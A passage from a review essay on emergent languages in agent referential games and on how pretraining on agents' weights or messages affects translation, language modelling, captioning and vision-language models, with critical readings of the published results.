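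Part of the disagreement is over what counts as generalising. To describe a new picture of a familiar kind of thing, the speaker only has to recognise the kind and send the usual message. A new combination of attributes is harder, because the listener has to interpret a message it may never have received. Compositional structure gives the listener a rule for doing so, but other regularities might work too. Failure to generalise doesn't prove that the language lacks structure, since Rita and colleagues found that speakers often gave new objects distinct messages that their listeners couldn't interpret.

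### Dividing messages into morphemes

Topographic similarity gives one number for a whole language and doesn't identify the meaning of any part. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, introduced a method for finding a language's morphemes, its smallest meaningful units. In English, "walked" has two, "walk" and "-ed". Their program, CSAR, starts with a set of messages and the attributes that each one should describe:

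1. Count how often each run of symbols occurs with each attribute or set of attributes.
2. Select the pair with the strongest association.
3. Remove that pair wherever both parts occur together.
4. Repeat with whatever is left.

The strength of an association is its mutual information,

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where x records whether the run of symbols is present, y records whether the meaning is present, and the sum covers all four combinations. If a run of symbols appears in exactly the half of the messages that describe red objects, I is 1 bit. If the two are unrelated, it is 0.

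Nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent language, so Boldt and Mortensen first tested the program on artificial languages with known morphemes, where it did better than methods borrowed from machine translation. On human captions, it matched "skier" with the combination of a person and skis. They then applied it to several emergent languages, including these three:

| Game | Morphemes found | Symbols per morpheme | Attributes per morpheme | Topographic similarity |
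|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects as lists of four attributes | 223 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Identify one picture of a shape | 1,124 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Identify different pictures that share a concept | 351 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Sixteen morphemes would be enough to name every attribute value in the first game, with four values per attribute, but the program found 223. Much of the excess came from synonyms. A typical meaning had the equivalent of about three equally common synonyms, while a typical form had the equivalent of only one and a half meanings. This makes sense because ambiguity, unlike synonymy, makes the listener more likely to fail. Most morphemes contained more than one symbol, so it would be a mistake to treat every symbol as a word.

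Morphemes that each encode about one attribute suggest a compositional language. But the game with the fewest attributes per morpheme, 1.0, also had a topographic similarity of almost zero, so the two measures can give conflicting results for the same language.

CSAR can also miss regular structure because its standard version ignores where in a message a run of symbols appears. In the systematic code for the four shapes, a means "red" in first position and "circle" in second. The association between a and "red" is only 0.31 bits, while that between aa and "red circle" is 0.81. The program would therefore list all four messages as indivisible units, although the code is perfectly regular. It could analyze Havrylov and Titov's prefix code incorrectly for the same reason. Boldt and Mortensen note that a future version could take position into account.

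### Translating messages into English

Levy and colleagues tried to translate whole messages without any examples of correct translations. Their agents described everyday photographs using six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The researchers took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages. They then used the messages and a set of English image captions for two standard training exercises, repairing damaged text and recovering an original text from the model's own translation of it, which is called back-translation.

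They repeated this for the four games that differed in how similar the distractors were to the target. BLEU compares each translation with five human captions of the photograph and keeps the best score. The CLIP score comes from a separate network that measures how well a text matches an image.

| Distractors in the game | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| One each from different other categories | 9.2 | 0.191 |
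| Same broad group | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Same category | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the translations closed between 18 and 29 percent of the gap between untrained agents and people. The translations usually mentioned the main object or theme but missed finer details. Some also added things that weren't in the image, such as a mouse. Levy and colleagues think the model may have padded its translations to the usual caption length.

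The same system scored 5.7 BLEU when translating Chinese captions into English, but the researchers had relatively few Chinese captions to train on, so the score doesn't show that the agents' languages are easier to translate than Chinese. A system that had only learned to write typical captions would also earn some BLEU points for any photograph. The comparison with untrained agents doesn't show how many, because the translations for those agents had no phrases in common with the training captions. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph would be a better check.

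The speakers mostly reused messages from training when they described test images, even though they had nearly 70 billion possible messages to choose from. Between 0.8 and 6.9 percent of the messages for test images were new, depending on the game. Each pair of agents trained on the same game also apparently developed its own way of describing the images, since the photographs whose messages translated well in one pair's language were not the ones that translated well in another's.

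Translation scores tended to be higher for languages whose whole messages corresponded closely to concepts, and lower for those with word-like symbols, where each symbol or position stood for a single attribute. These correlations are tentative because they come from only a few languages per game.

### Building a compositional code

Researchers can also try to make agents produce a compositional language. In *CtD* ("composition through decomposition"), Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov do this by training their codebook speaker in two steps. The speaker first learns a symbol for each concept from groups of targets that share that concept, then describes combinations of concepts with several symbols from the same codebook. The researchers tested the agents on combinations that had not appeared in training.

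| Dataset | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract objects with five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Pictures of two handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

The agents in the "first step only" column had never practised describing combinations, yet they could do so by putting together symbols they had learned separately. After both steps, every symbol for the abstract objects and coloured shapes corresponded to exactly one concept.

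The agents had a lot of help besides the grouping of targets. The researchers gave the speaker exactly as many symbols as there were concepts, and set the length of each message to the number of concepts it had to describe. When the speaker saw one target at a time in the first step, accuracy on the abstract objects hardly changed, but the match between symbols and concepts fell almost to chance. The messages were less compositional when the method was used on photographs of everyday scenes.

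The QR codes are stronger evidence that agents can generalise without a compositional language. They contained the same kind of information as the abstract objects, but as black-and-white patterns in which no visible part corresponds to a single attribute. Agents that skipped the first step identified 98 percent of new combinations, even though their symbols matched the underlying concepts with a score of only 0.17 out of 1. The agents may have been describing the patterns themselves, which a listener could match to an unfamiliar QR code without knowing what it stood for.

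## Moving the agents' weights into a translation model

Li and colleagues tested whether networks that learn an invented code also learn something useful for human language. They trained agents on a referential game, discarded the messages, rebuilt the networks as a translation system, and fine-tuned it on a limited number of translated sentences. This system scored higher than a baseline trained from scratch in all 28 of their main comparisons, sometimes with more than twice the BLEU score. But most of the scores were low, and it is unclear from the experiments how much of the improvement came from the game.

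### Rebuilding the agents

A simple neural translator has an encoder, which compresses the source sentence into a vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into a sentence in the target language. The listener in a referential game already turns a string of symbols into a vector, and the speaker turns a vector into a string of symbols.

A translation model needs two vocabularies, but a speaker and listener from the same game share one, so Li and colleagues trained two speaker-listener pairs separately, one for each human language. To translate from English to German, they used the listener from the "English" pair as the encoder and the speaker from the "German" pair as the decoder. The other two networks formed the German-to-English system. The design follows earlier work by Lee and colleagues, whose speakers also learned from human captions.

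During the game, Li and colleagues' agents saw 50,000 COCO photographs without captions, and no human language. Each game had as many symbols as the matching language had word pieces in the translation data, and the maximum message length, 15 to 18 symbols, was close to the average sentence length. But the symbols had no connection with the word pieces that later replaced them. If anything useful carried over, it had to be general, such as how to turn a string into a vector or a vector into a string.

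In the game, that vector represents an image, and each pair learned its own projection of images, so one pair's speaker may not be able to use a vector from the other pair's listener. Li and colleagues therefore put a small network, called an adapter, between the encoder and the decoder to add a learned correction to the vector. They trained the adapter together with the rest of the translator. In preliminary experiments, giving both pairs the same image projection did not affect translation, so a shared image representation does not seem essential.

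### A penalty that fades

Fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences can quickly overwrite what a network learned earlier. Li and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty to the translation loss:

total loss = translation loss + aₖ × ‖w − w\*‖²

Here w stands for the encoder's and decoder's current weights, w\* for their values at the end of the game, and k for the number of updates so far. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between w and w\*. It does not apply to the adapter.

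The penalty's strength, aₖ, falls during fine-tuning. The argument for this is statistical. The penalty expresses a prior belief that good weights lie near w\*, and evidence from the translation data should eventually outweigh that belief. Li and colleagues tried two schedules:

exponential: aₖ = 5 × 0.998ᵏ

inverse: aₖ = 5/k

| Update | Exponential | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.99 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.09 | 0.05 |
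| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

The exponential penalty halves about every 346 updates. With batches of 128 sentence pairs, each halving takes about 87 passes through a training set of 500 pairs, but only one and a half passes through a set of 29,000. The penalty therefore lasts for many more passes when data is scarce, as the statistical argument requires. The inverse penalty drops much faster at first, but is stronger than the exponential penalty after about 4,200 updates. The inverse penalty gave better translations in all 12 comparisons with 10,000 or more pairs, but neither schedule was consistently better with fewer.

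A constant penalty can work nearly as well as a fading one if researchers tune its strength for each amount of data. For English to German, the best constant penalties scored 8.26 BLEU with 500 pairs and 24.50 with 29,000, compared with 8.44 and 25.92 for the best fading ones. But a constant strength of 0.005, which worked well with 500 pairs, cut the score with 29,000 pairs to 13.15. The main advantage of a fading penalty is that the same settings work for small and large training sets.

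### Gains in points and percentages

Li and colleagues fine-tuned on text from two datasets, Multi30k and Europarl. Multi30k contains English image captions with German and Czech translations, and they used only the text. Europarl contains proceedings of the European Parliament, and they used short sentences in English, French and Romanian. The table shows some of the results. The scores for the full system come from whichever penalty schedule did better.

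| Direction | Sentence pairs | Baseline BLEU | Full system BLEU | Gain in points | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 1,000 | 1.84 | 5.46 | 3.62 | 196.7 |
| Czech to English | 1,000 | 6.69 | 11.05 | 4.36 | 65.1 |
| English to German | 1,000 | 5.78 | 10.77 | 4.99 | 86.3 |
| German to English | 1,000 | 6.41 | 12.81 | 6.40 | 99.8 |
| Romanian to English | 1,000 | 3.03 | 6.52 | 3.49 | 115.1 |
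| French to English | 1,000 | 2.40 | 4.20 | 1.80 | 75.0 |
| English to German | 29,000 | 20.36 | 25.92 | 5.56 | 27.3 |

The largest percentage gain, 196.7 percent for English to Czech, is over one of the lowest baselines. In points, it is smaller than the lowest percentage gain in the table, which is for English to German with 29,000 pairs.

Li and colleagues suggest that the method may particularly suit languages more distant from English, citing especially large gains for Czech and Romanian. The evidence is mixed. With 1,000 pairs, Czech gained fewer points than German in both directions, and a smaller percentage when translating into English. Romanian, however, gained more than French in both points and percentage with 500 and 1,000 pairs.

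More impressively, the gains did not shrink as the training data grew, though one might expect a head start to matter less once the baseline has more to learn from. From German to English, the full system led the baseline by 5.75 points with 500 pairs and by 6.41 with 29,000.

These experiments simulate a shortage of translated sentences, but they give the systems slightly more help than a real shortage would allow. The researchers used all 29,000 training pairs to decide how to split captions into word pieces, even for systems that then trained on only 500. They also had 1,014 further pairs for validation, and used the English-German ones to set the penalty. A team with only 500 translated sentences would have neither advantage. These advantages affect the absolute scores more than the comparison, because the baseline used the same word pieces and had its own extensive search for good settings.

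### What each part contributes

The full system differs from the baseline in its game pretraining, its adapter and its penalty. Li and colleagues tested several combinations of these, which makes it possible to estimate how much each part helped. These are the BLEU scores for English to German, with the inverse penalty wherever there is one:

| System | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
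| Baseline | 4.28 | 5.78 | 15.23 |
| Adapter only | 5.21 | 7.25 | 16.90 |
| Pretraining only | 6.48 | 8.47 | 16.33 |
| Pretraining and penalty | 4.17 | 5.72 | 16.60 |
| Pretraining and adapter | 7.52 | 9.25 | 17.59 |
| All three | 8.44 | 10.46 | 21.59 |

With 500 pairs, pretraining helps most, adding 2.20 points to the baseline and 2.31 to the version with an adapter. The adapter adds about one point with or without pretraining, whereas from Romanian to English, the two together added more than the sum of their separate gains.

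The components' contributions are very different with 10,000 pairs. Once the adapter is in place, pretraining adds only 0.69 points. The penalty then adds another 4.00, which is nearly two thirds of the full system's lead over the baseline.

The penalty hurts when there is little data and no adapter. With 500 pairs, it lowers the pretrained system's score from 6.48 to 4.17, slightly below the baseline. This is probably because it keeps the encoder and decoder near weights that suited a game about images, and no other part of the system is free to adjust. With an adapter, the network can learn to connect them while their weights stay close to where they started. With 29,000 pairs, the penalty helps even without an adapter, raising the score from 21.43 to 23.19.

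The published percentage gains are for the full system over a baseline that has no adapter. If the baseline also has an adapter, the English-to-German gain falls from 97 to 62 percent with 500 pairs and from 86 to 49 percent with 1,000 pairs.

### How much comes from the game

The comparison between the baseline and pretraining alone is the clearest evidence that pretraining helps. The two systems differ only in their starting weights, and the pretrained one does better with every amount of data. But this comparison cannot show that communication matters, because the study did not test any other kind of pretraining. Copying random strings of symbols, for example, might have helped the networks just as much.

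The penalty raises a similar problem. It can improve translation by preserving useful weights from the game, or by limiting how far the weights can move to fit a small training set, which is an ordinary safeguard against overfitting and does not require a game. Li and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the baseline an adapter and a penalty that held its weights near their random starting values. Without that test, it is unclear whether the penalty's four-point gain with 10,000 pairs depends on the game.

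Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They studied translation systems that receive a picture along with the sentence. Earlier research had found such systems more accurate than text-only ones. Their own systems had a gate that controlled how much visual information entered the translation. These systems achieved similar gains, but the gate's average weight fell to less than a ten-billionth, so the trained systems were ignoring the pictures. Wu and colleagues concluded that the pictures had acted as noise during training, which reduced overfitting. Their systems differed from Li and colleagues', but the study shows that researchers can easily mistake a safeguard against overfitting for a benefit of visual information.

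Li and colleagues also tried training only the adapter, with the encoder and decoder frozen at their values from the game, and the system scored 0 BLEU. This confirms that the pretrained weights contained no knowledge of English or German. It is weak evidence about whether they contained more general skills, because a frozen decoder can't produce German if it has never learned which outputs stand for which German word pieces. Freezing only the recurrent parts of the network and letting the system relearn its input and output vocabularies would be more informative.

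They looked for signs of visual grounding as well. If the agents had learned something about the visible world, pretraining should help more with image captions than with parliamentary debates. Li and colleagues report that it did not. Whether this is right depends on how one measures the gains. Averaged over the four directions for each kind of text, they were:

| Sentence pairs | Captions | Parliament |
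|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.9 points (109%) | 2.0 points (106%) |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points (112%) | 2.6 points (95%) |
| 10,000 | 5.3 points (39%) | 3.6 points (48%) |

The percentage gains were similar for captions and debates, but captions gained more points with every amount of data. Neither measure shows whether the agents' weights help more with captions, because captions are easier to translate and the two datasets involve different languages. Translating captions and debates between the same two languages would be a fairer test, preferably with baselines of similar quality.

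### Better players and longer messages

If the game teaches something useful, agents that play it better should make better translators. Li and colleagues saved agents during training when their accuracy in the game was near 50, 80, 95, 98.5 and 99.5 percent. They tried all 25 combinations of source and target agents, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each. Translation from English to German and from Romanian to English tended to improve as game accuracy rose, although some weaker players made better translators than stronger ones.

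Every system had the same adapter and penalty, so the trend must come from the pretrained weights. However, the more accurate agents had also trained for longer, and longer training on some other task with strings of symbols might have had the same effect.

Message length mattered much less. Li and colleagues varied the maximum from 5 to 60 symbols while keeping game accuracy between about 99.3 and 99.6 percent. Translation was worse with a limit of five symbols but otherwise changed little. The captions averaged 15 word pieces and messages usually filled the whole length allowed, so the agents evidently didn't need practice with strings as long as the sentences they would later translate.

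### Much stronger results without pretraining

Even Li and colleagues' full system scored well below other translators trained on the same captions. It reached 25.92 BLEU, and their baseline reached 20.36. Wu and colleagues trained a small text-only Transformer from scratch on the same 29,000 English-German pairs, and it scored 41.02. *Exploring the Necessity of Visual Modality in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2024) lists a score of 33.70 for an older recurrent network. The papers may have calculated BLEU slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the full system scored 8 points below the recurrent network and 15 below the Transformer.

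One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' encoder has to fit the whole sentence into a single vector. A Transformer's decoder can instead use attention to draw on the encoder's representation of every source word as it produces the translation. The single vector suits weight transfer, because the game's listener and speaker also each link messages to images through one vector. The game would not have trained attention between an encoder and decoder, so those connections would have had to be learned from scratch. Li and colleagues also had some reason to choose recurrent networks, since earlier research had found that they matched or slightly outperformed Transformers when there were few sentence pairs.

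Wu and colleagues' result also shows how much careful tuning can achieve. A standard Transformer with 49.1 million parameters scored 38.33, and shrinking it to 2.6 million raised the score by 2.7 points because the large version was overfitting. On the same 29,000 pairs, game pretraining without an adapter or penalty added only 1.1 points to a much weaker baseline. Li and colleagues' finding that pretraining helped their own network still stands, but these results make it doubtful that a stronger translator would gain as much.

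### Translation for languages with little text

Li and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept, not an attempt to achieve state-of-the-art results. They hoped eventually to help languages that lack even the raw text needed for ordinary pretraining. For languages with at least some text, researchers now usually start from a model already trained on many other languages.

Mullov and Waibel (2025), in *Few-Shot Learning Translation from New Languages*, used about as little translated text as Li and colleagues. They first trained a translator on 158 million sentences covering 14 languages. To add a new language, they learned vectors for its words from untranslated text, used a bilingual dictionary to align them with the English vectors, and fine-tuned the translator on a few translated sentences. With 23 million untranslated Tagalog sentences and 32 translated ones, the system scored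 19.7 BLEU into English on Flores, a test based on Wikipedia articles. In the best cases, it passed 15 BLEU with 31,250 untranslated sentences and 500 translated ones.

The method can also fail badly. Kannada, Sinhala and Nepali stayed below 5 BLEU even though Mullov and Waibel had about 10 million sentences or more in each. They blame poor dictionaries for much of this. For Waray, a language of the Philippines, they found that nearly half the sentences in one cleaned web collection followed fixed templates for describing species or places.

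*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of much larger translation models from Meta that supports 1,600 languages. The team started with the language model Llama 3 and continued its pretraining on text in many languages. Part of the training data was synthetic. The team translated ordinary text with existing models and searched large collections for sentences that happened to be translations of each other.

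To estimate how many languages the models understood, the team had them translate Bible verses into English. The best model conveyed the core meaning of most sentences from about 440 languages, twice as many as NLLB-200, Meta's earlier 200-language system. Translating into these languages is harder than translating from them. On chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, one of the new models averaged 60.7 from English into languages with plenty of data, but only 18.8 into those with very little.

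Broad multilingual pretraining is difficult to replace with fine-tuning and retrieved examples. Alastruey and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 3 on 25 languages, most of them difficult, and gave it similar translated examples with each input. It scored 20.1 chrF++ when translating from English into the 20 hardest languages, while their multilingual model scored 24.1 without the fine-tuning or the examples.

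Smaller teams can also build on such models. *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT* (2026) used a rented graphics processor to adapt NLLB-200 to Limbum, a Cameroonian language the model did not support. The adapted model reached about 47 chrF++ with 7,070 translated pairs, fewer than in Li and colleagues' 10,000-pair experiments.

Li and colleagues compared game pretraining only with no pretraining, so their results do not show whether it would improve a multilingual model. Their systems could still have some practical value despite their low scores. Mullov and Waibel cite earlier work on Turkish in which a translation system that scored 5 BLEU on Flores was good enough to start improving through back-translation. Several of Li and colleagues' systems passed 5 BLEU with 1,000 sentence pairs or fewer, though on simpler sentences. But back-translation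 needs a supply of untranslated text, which the languages Li and colleagues most wanted to help do not have.

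## Pretraining new models on the agents' messages

Weight transfer requires the human-language model to reuse the small recurrent networks that played the game. Yao and colleagues instead kept only the agents' messages, which any model that reads token sequences could learn from. Pretraining on the messages made it much easier to model ten human languages from a small amount of text. But nearly all of the benefit came from the first 2 million tokens, and human text was a better source when it was plentiful.

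### From photographs to a corpus

Yao and colleagues trained their agents on more than 2.8 million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. The agents never saw the captions. Training took less than 12 hours on one graphics card. The speaker then wrote messages about the images. At 15 symbols per message, 2 million tokens come to about 133,000 messages, and one message per image would give about 42 million tokens.

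The speaker learned from blended Gumbel-Softmax messages. Yao and colleagues also tried the straight-through version and found that it did not help further with the human-language tasks, but they gave no figures.

A new six-layer Transformer then learned to predict each symbol in this corpus from the ones before it. For fine-tuning, Yao and colleagues used 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of ten languages, picked by hand to cover different families: Danish, Basque, Japanese, Romanian, Finnish, Indonesian, Kazakh, Hebrew, Urdu and Persian. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for the baseline, a Transformer trained from scratch.

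As with weight transfer, nothing the model has learned about particular symbols applies to human words. Boldt and Mortensen, who later turned corpus transfer into a benchmark with the same ten languages, therefore reset the layers that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. Only the layers in between, which combine information from different positions in the text, keep their pretrained weights.

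### A large gain from a small corpus

Pretraining on 2 million message tokens cut perplexity by an average of 24.6 percent across the ten languages, equivalent to a drop of about 0.28 nats in cross-entropy. For comparison, Yao and colleagues pretrained Transformers on Spanish Wikipedia and on an artificial corpus of balanced brackets, which the messages usually matched or beat.

With 2 million tokens of each, pretraining on the messages helped more than pretraining on Spanish for all ten languages. With 5 million, the two were about equal for most languages. Yao and colleagues report that Spanish was better once the corpora exceeded 15 million tokens. Going from 2 million to 30 million tokens lowered perplexity by a further 23.8 percent for Spanish but by only 2.4 percent for the messages, which brought the messages' total reduction from 24.6 percent to about 26 percent.

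Yao and colleagues suggest that the messages are easier to model because they are simple and repetitive, and all describe images. The speaker used about 2,500 of its 4,035 symbols, while the Spanish corpus had a vocabulary of 50,000. In 2 million tokens, each symbol it used appears about 800 times on average, and each Spanish word about 40 times. A model can learn the simpler language's patterns from a small sample, but soon has little left to learn.

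The training schedule may also have made small Spanish corpora look worse. Each pretraining run processed about 96 million tokens regardless of corpus size, so the model went through a 2-million-token corpus 48 times and a 30-million-token corpus about three times. Repeating the smaller corpus so often may have made the model start to memorise the Spanish text instead of learning patterns that would carry over to other languages.

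The agents' messages beat 2 million tokens of Spanish, but this has little practical value because anyone pretraining on Spanish can get far more. A team building a model of Basque, for example, could use well over 30 million tokens of Spanish, and Spanish was already the better source at 30 million. The messages would be more useful if adding them to a large human corpus improved the model. Yao and colleagues propose combining the two but did not test it. They also did not try to optimise the agents' language for transfer, as *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* later did.

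### Which features of the messages matter

To find out where the gain came from, Yao and colleagues altered the game or the corpus and measured the effect on Romanian and Hebrew, using 15 million pretraining tokens in each case. The table shows perplexity, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Pretraining corpus | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 (1) | 446 (8) |
| Messages | 198 (4) | 375 (14) |
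| Messages with their symbols shuffled | 211 (1) | 383 (4) |
| Messages from games about random inputs | 245 (28) | 489 (77) |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 (21) | 575 (24) |

Pretraining on messages from an untrained speaker left the model worse off than no pretraining, with perplexity 18 percent higher for Romanian and 29 percent higher for Hebrew. But this speaker also used its symbols much more evenly than the trained speaker did. The entropy of its symbol frequencies was 7.98, compared with 3.7 for the trained speaker. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of learning to communicate from the effect of using some symbols much more than others.

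To test whether the images matter, Yao and colleagues replaced the image features with random vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation, then trained three pairs of agents. One pair passed 90 percent accuracy in the game, and the other two never got above 5 percent. Pretraining on the language from the successful game gave a perplexity of 388 on Hebrew, while pretraining on the languages from the failed games gave 509 and 573. The average of 489 is poor mainly because two of the three games failed.

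Yao and colleagues point out that 388 is worse than the 375 achieved with real images. But the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 14 for the ordinary messages, and the successful game about noise kept 82 percent of the gain over no pretraining. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a language model may benefit almost as much from messages about noise as from messages about photographs, if the agents learn to communicate. They do seem more likely to learn when the game uses real images.

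Pretraining on messages with the symbols shuffled within each message also gave most of the benefit. The original messages lowered perplexity by 67 points for Romanian and 71 for Hebrew, and the shuffled messages lowered it by 54 and 63, about 81 and 89 percent as much. Yao and colleagues conclude that the order of the symbols carries some useful structure. The Romanian results support this, because the 13-point difference is large compared with the variation between runs, but the 8-point difference for Hebrew could easily be chance.

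Shuffling changes the order of the symbols in each message but not how many times each one appears, so symbols that tended to appear together still do, and each symbol's overall frequency stays the same. For example, in the speaker's message for a photograph of a kitchen, five of the 15 symbols were 1777. Whatever order the symbols come in, a model can still predict more 1777s after seeing two of them. Yao and colleagues could have measured how much co-occurrence contributes by drawing every symbol independently, with the same overall frequencies, but they did not report such a test.

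### Corpus transfer and weight transfer compared

To compare corpus transfer with Li and colleagues' weight transfer, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the speaker's GRU directly as a model of Romanian or Hebrew. They also pretrained a new GRU of the same design on the speaker's messages.

| Model | Romanian perplexity | Hebrew perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's GRU, fine-tuned directly | 655 (40) | 1,105 (6) |
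| New GRU, pretrained on messages | 553 (53) | 1,056 (55) |
| Transformer, pretrained on messages | 198 (4) | 375 (14) |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 265 (1) | 446 (8) |

Most of corpus transfer's advantage for Romanian, a perplexity of 198 compared with 655, comes from the Transformer. When both methods use a GRU, corpus transfer lowers perplexity by 16 percent for Romanian and 4 percent for Hebrew. The Hebrew difference, 49 points, is smaller than the standard deviation of the corpus-transfer runs.

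Yao and colleagues suggest that corpus transfer may have done better because of self-distillation, in which a network trained on the outputs of another network of the same design sometimes outperforms the original. A simpler explanation is that the new GRU had already learned to predict the next token in running text, which is also the final task, whereas the speaker had learned to turn an image into a short message.

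A more serious problem is that neither the main results nor the appendix includes a GRU that learned Romanian or Hebrew from scratch. Without that baseline, the experiment can't show that either kind of pretraining helped the GRU. Weight transfer might even have hurt its performance. Both pretrained GRUs did far worse than a Transformer with no pretraining.

Corpus transfer still has a practical advantage, since researchers can choose the second model without making it play the game. Enlarging the agents is not an easy alternative, because Yao and colleagues found that languages from agents with two- and three-layer GRUs transferred less well than those from one-layer agents.

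### Learning to caption images

Language modelling tests whether the corpus contains useful patterns, but not whether the messages mean anything. Image captioning depends more directly on meaning, because the model has to connect words with what is in a picture.

Yao and colleagues trained a new Transformer to produce the speaker's message for each image in Conceptual Captions. The Transformer received features from an object-detection network instead of the single feature vector given to the speaker. They then fine-tuned it on COCO photographs with English captions. They also pretrained another model on Conceptual Captions' own English captions, as a likely upper limit on performance.

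They carried over only the encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, because carrying over the decoder too gave worse results. The decoder had to learn to write English from scratch, so any benefit must come from learning which features of an image help to predict a message, not from practice at producing strings of symbols.

The table gives BLEU and CIDEr scores. Both measure overlap with human captions, but CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset.

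| English captions for fine-tuning | Measure | No pretraining | Pretrained on messages | Pretrained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | BLEU | 14.1 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| 5,000 | CIDEr | 30.8 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| 50,000 | BLEU | 26.3 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| 50,000 | CIDEr | 78.3 | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| About 500,000 | BLEU | 35.8 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| About 500,000 | CIDEr | 117.5 | 118.1 | 118.5 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that messages provided half the benefit of English captions without anyone having to write one. This is roughly true with 50,000 captions, where messages added 0.9 BLEU points and English added 1.9. With 5,000 captions, when pretraining was most needed, messages provided only a little over a quarter of the benefit on either measure.

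With the full dataset, neither kind of pretraining made much difference. Yao and colleagues think that COCO's captions are uniform enough for a model to learn most of their patterns from half a million examples, and that noisier captions from the web add little. With larger amounts of COCO data, the advantage of pretraining was greatest after one pass through the data and shrank with further training. Pretraining could therefore still help a team that has many captions but wants to adapt a model quickly. However, pretraining the captioning model took about two days on eight graphics cards, while fine-tuning it took an hour on one.

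In a smaller experiment, Yao and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered. They pretrained on 450,000 COCO examples with machine-made strings in place of the English captions, then fine-tuned on 50,000 other examples with English captions.

| Strings used in pretraining | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Messages | 62.5 (1.4) |
| No pretraining | 60.9 (0.5) |
| Random bracket strings | 59.5 (0.2) |
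| Shuffled messages | 59.2 (0.5) |

The bracket strings had no connection with the images, and pretraining on them slightly hurt captioning. Shuffled messages also hurt it, although they contained the same symbols as the intact messages, which helped. In language modelling, by contrast, shuffling preserved most of the gain. One possible reason is that a captioning model can't predict the next symbol of a shuffled message however well it interprets the image, so much of its training signal is noise. However, the gain from intact messages was only 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. These results are better evidence that unsuitable pretraining hurts captioning than that the agents' messages help it.

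### Vision-language models

In *Emergent Corpus Pre-Training Benefits Vision Language Models*, Ogunleye, Vickery and Lourentzou (2025) applied corpus transfer to models that take pictures and text as input. They report relative accuracy gains of 108.6 percent on one task, from a very low baseline, and 69.6 percent on another.

That first task is to find the part of a picture that matches a phrase, such as "woman with red jacket". The researchers used OFA, a Transformer that can handle several kinds of vision-and-language task, and started it from random weights. They pretrained it with the speaker's messages in place of English phrases, then trained it on the task in English. In a similar test of answering questions about pictures, the messages replaced the answers during pretraining.

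Ogunleye, Vickery and Lourentzou's poster, *Emergent Corpus Pre-training Benefits Vision Language Modeling*, gives each version's accuracy as a percentage. Of the two test sets for matching phrases, the first contains pictures of people and the second contains pictures of other objects.

| Task and data | No pretraining | Pretrained on messages | Pretrained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases, validation | 10.03 | 23.77 | 40.15 |
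| Matching phrases, people | 13.88 | 28.89 | 45.90 |
| Matching phrases, other objects | 9.72 | 18.84 | 31.34 |
| Answering questions, validation | 49.33 | 50.61 | 56.66 |
| Answering questions, test | 40.80 | 45.49 | 51.26 |

The 108.6 percent gain apparently refers to pictures of people, where accuracy rose by 15 percentage points, from 13.88 to 28.89. The improvement is substantial, but the model still failed on more than two thirds of the phrases. Pretraining on English raised accuracy by 32 points, so the gain from the messages was 47 percent as large. The ratio was similar for the other two sets of phrases, and close to what Yao and colleagues found for captioning with 50,000 captions.

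Question answering improved less. Pretraining on the agents' messages added 4.7 points on the test set, compared with 10.5 for English. On the validation set, it added 1.3 points, compared with 7.3 for English.

These gains cannot all be attributed to the agents' language, because the pretrained models also had extra practice with pictures, which the baseline did not have. Comparing them with models pretrained on the same pictures but with shuffled or unrelated messages would show how much the language itself contributed. This comparison matters because such messages did slight harm in Yao and colleagues' captioning experiment.

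The 69.6 percent gain was for visual entailment, in which the model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. Ogunleye and colleagues reused the model they had pretrained to match messages with pictures, so the benefit carried over to a different task. PLAN Lab's *EC-VLM* (2025), the project's web page, reports that message pretraining beat the baseline with every amount of training data and came closer to English pretraining as the data increased. In captioning, though, both kinds of pretraining lost most of their advantage when data was plentiful.

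The messages contain some recognisable patterns. PLAN Lab found that symbol 2430 was associated with broccoli and symbol 222 with food in general, and that the symbols after 222 narrowed down the kind of food. One three-symbol sequence was associated with zebras at two positions in the message, though sometimes also with giraffes. Yao and colleagues noticed that their speaker's messages about vehicles might start with 2340 and those about indoor scenes with two 1777s. But both groups relied on selected examples, and those from Yao and colleagues include an airliner and a truck whose message begins with 1777.

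### Training LLaVA on messages

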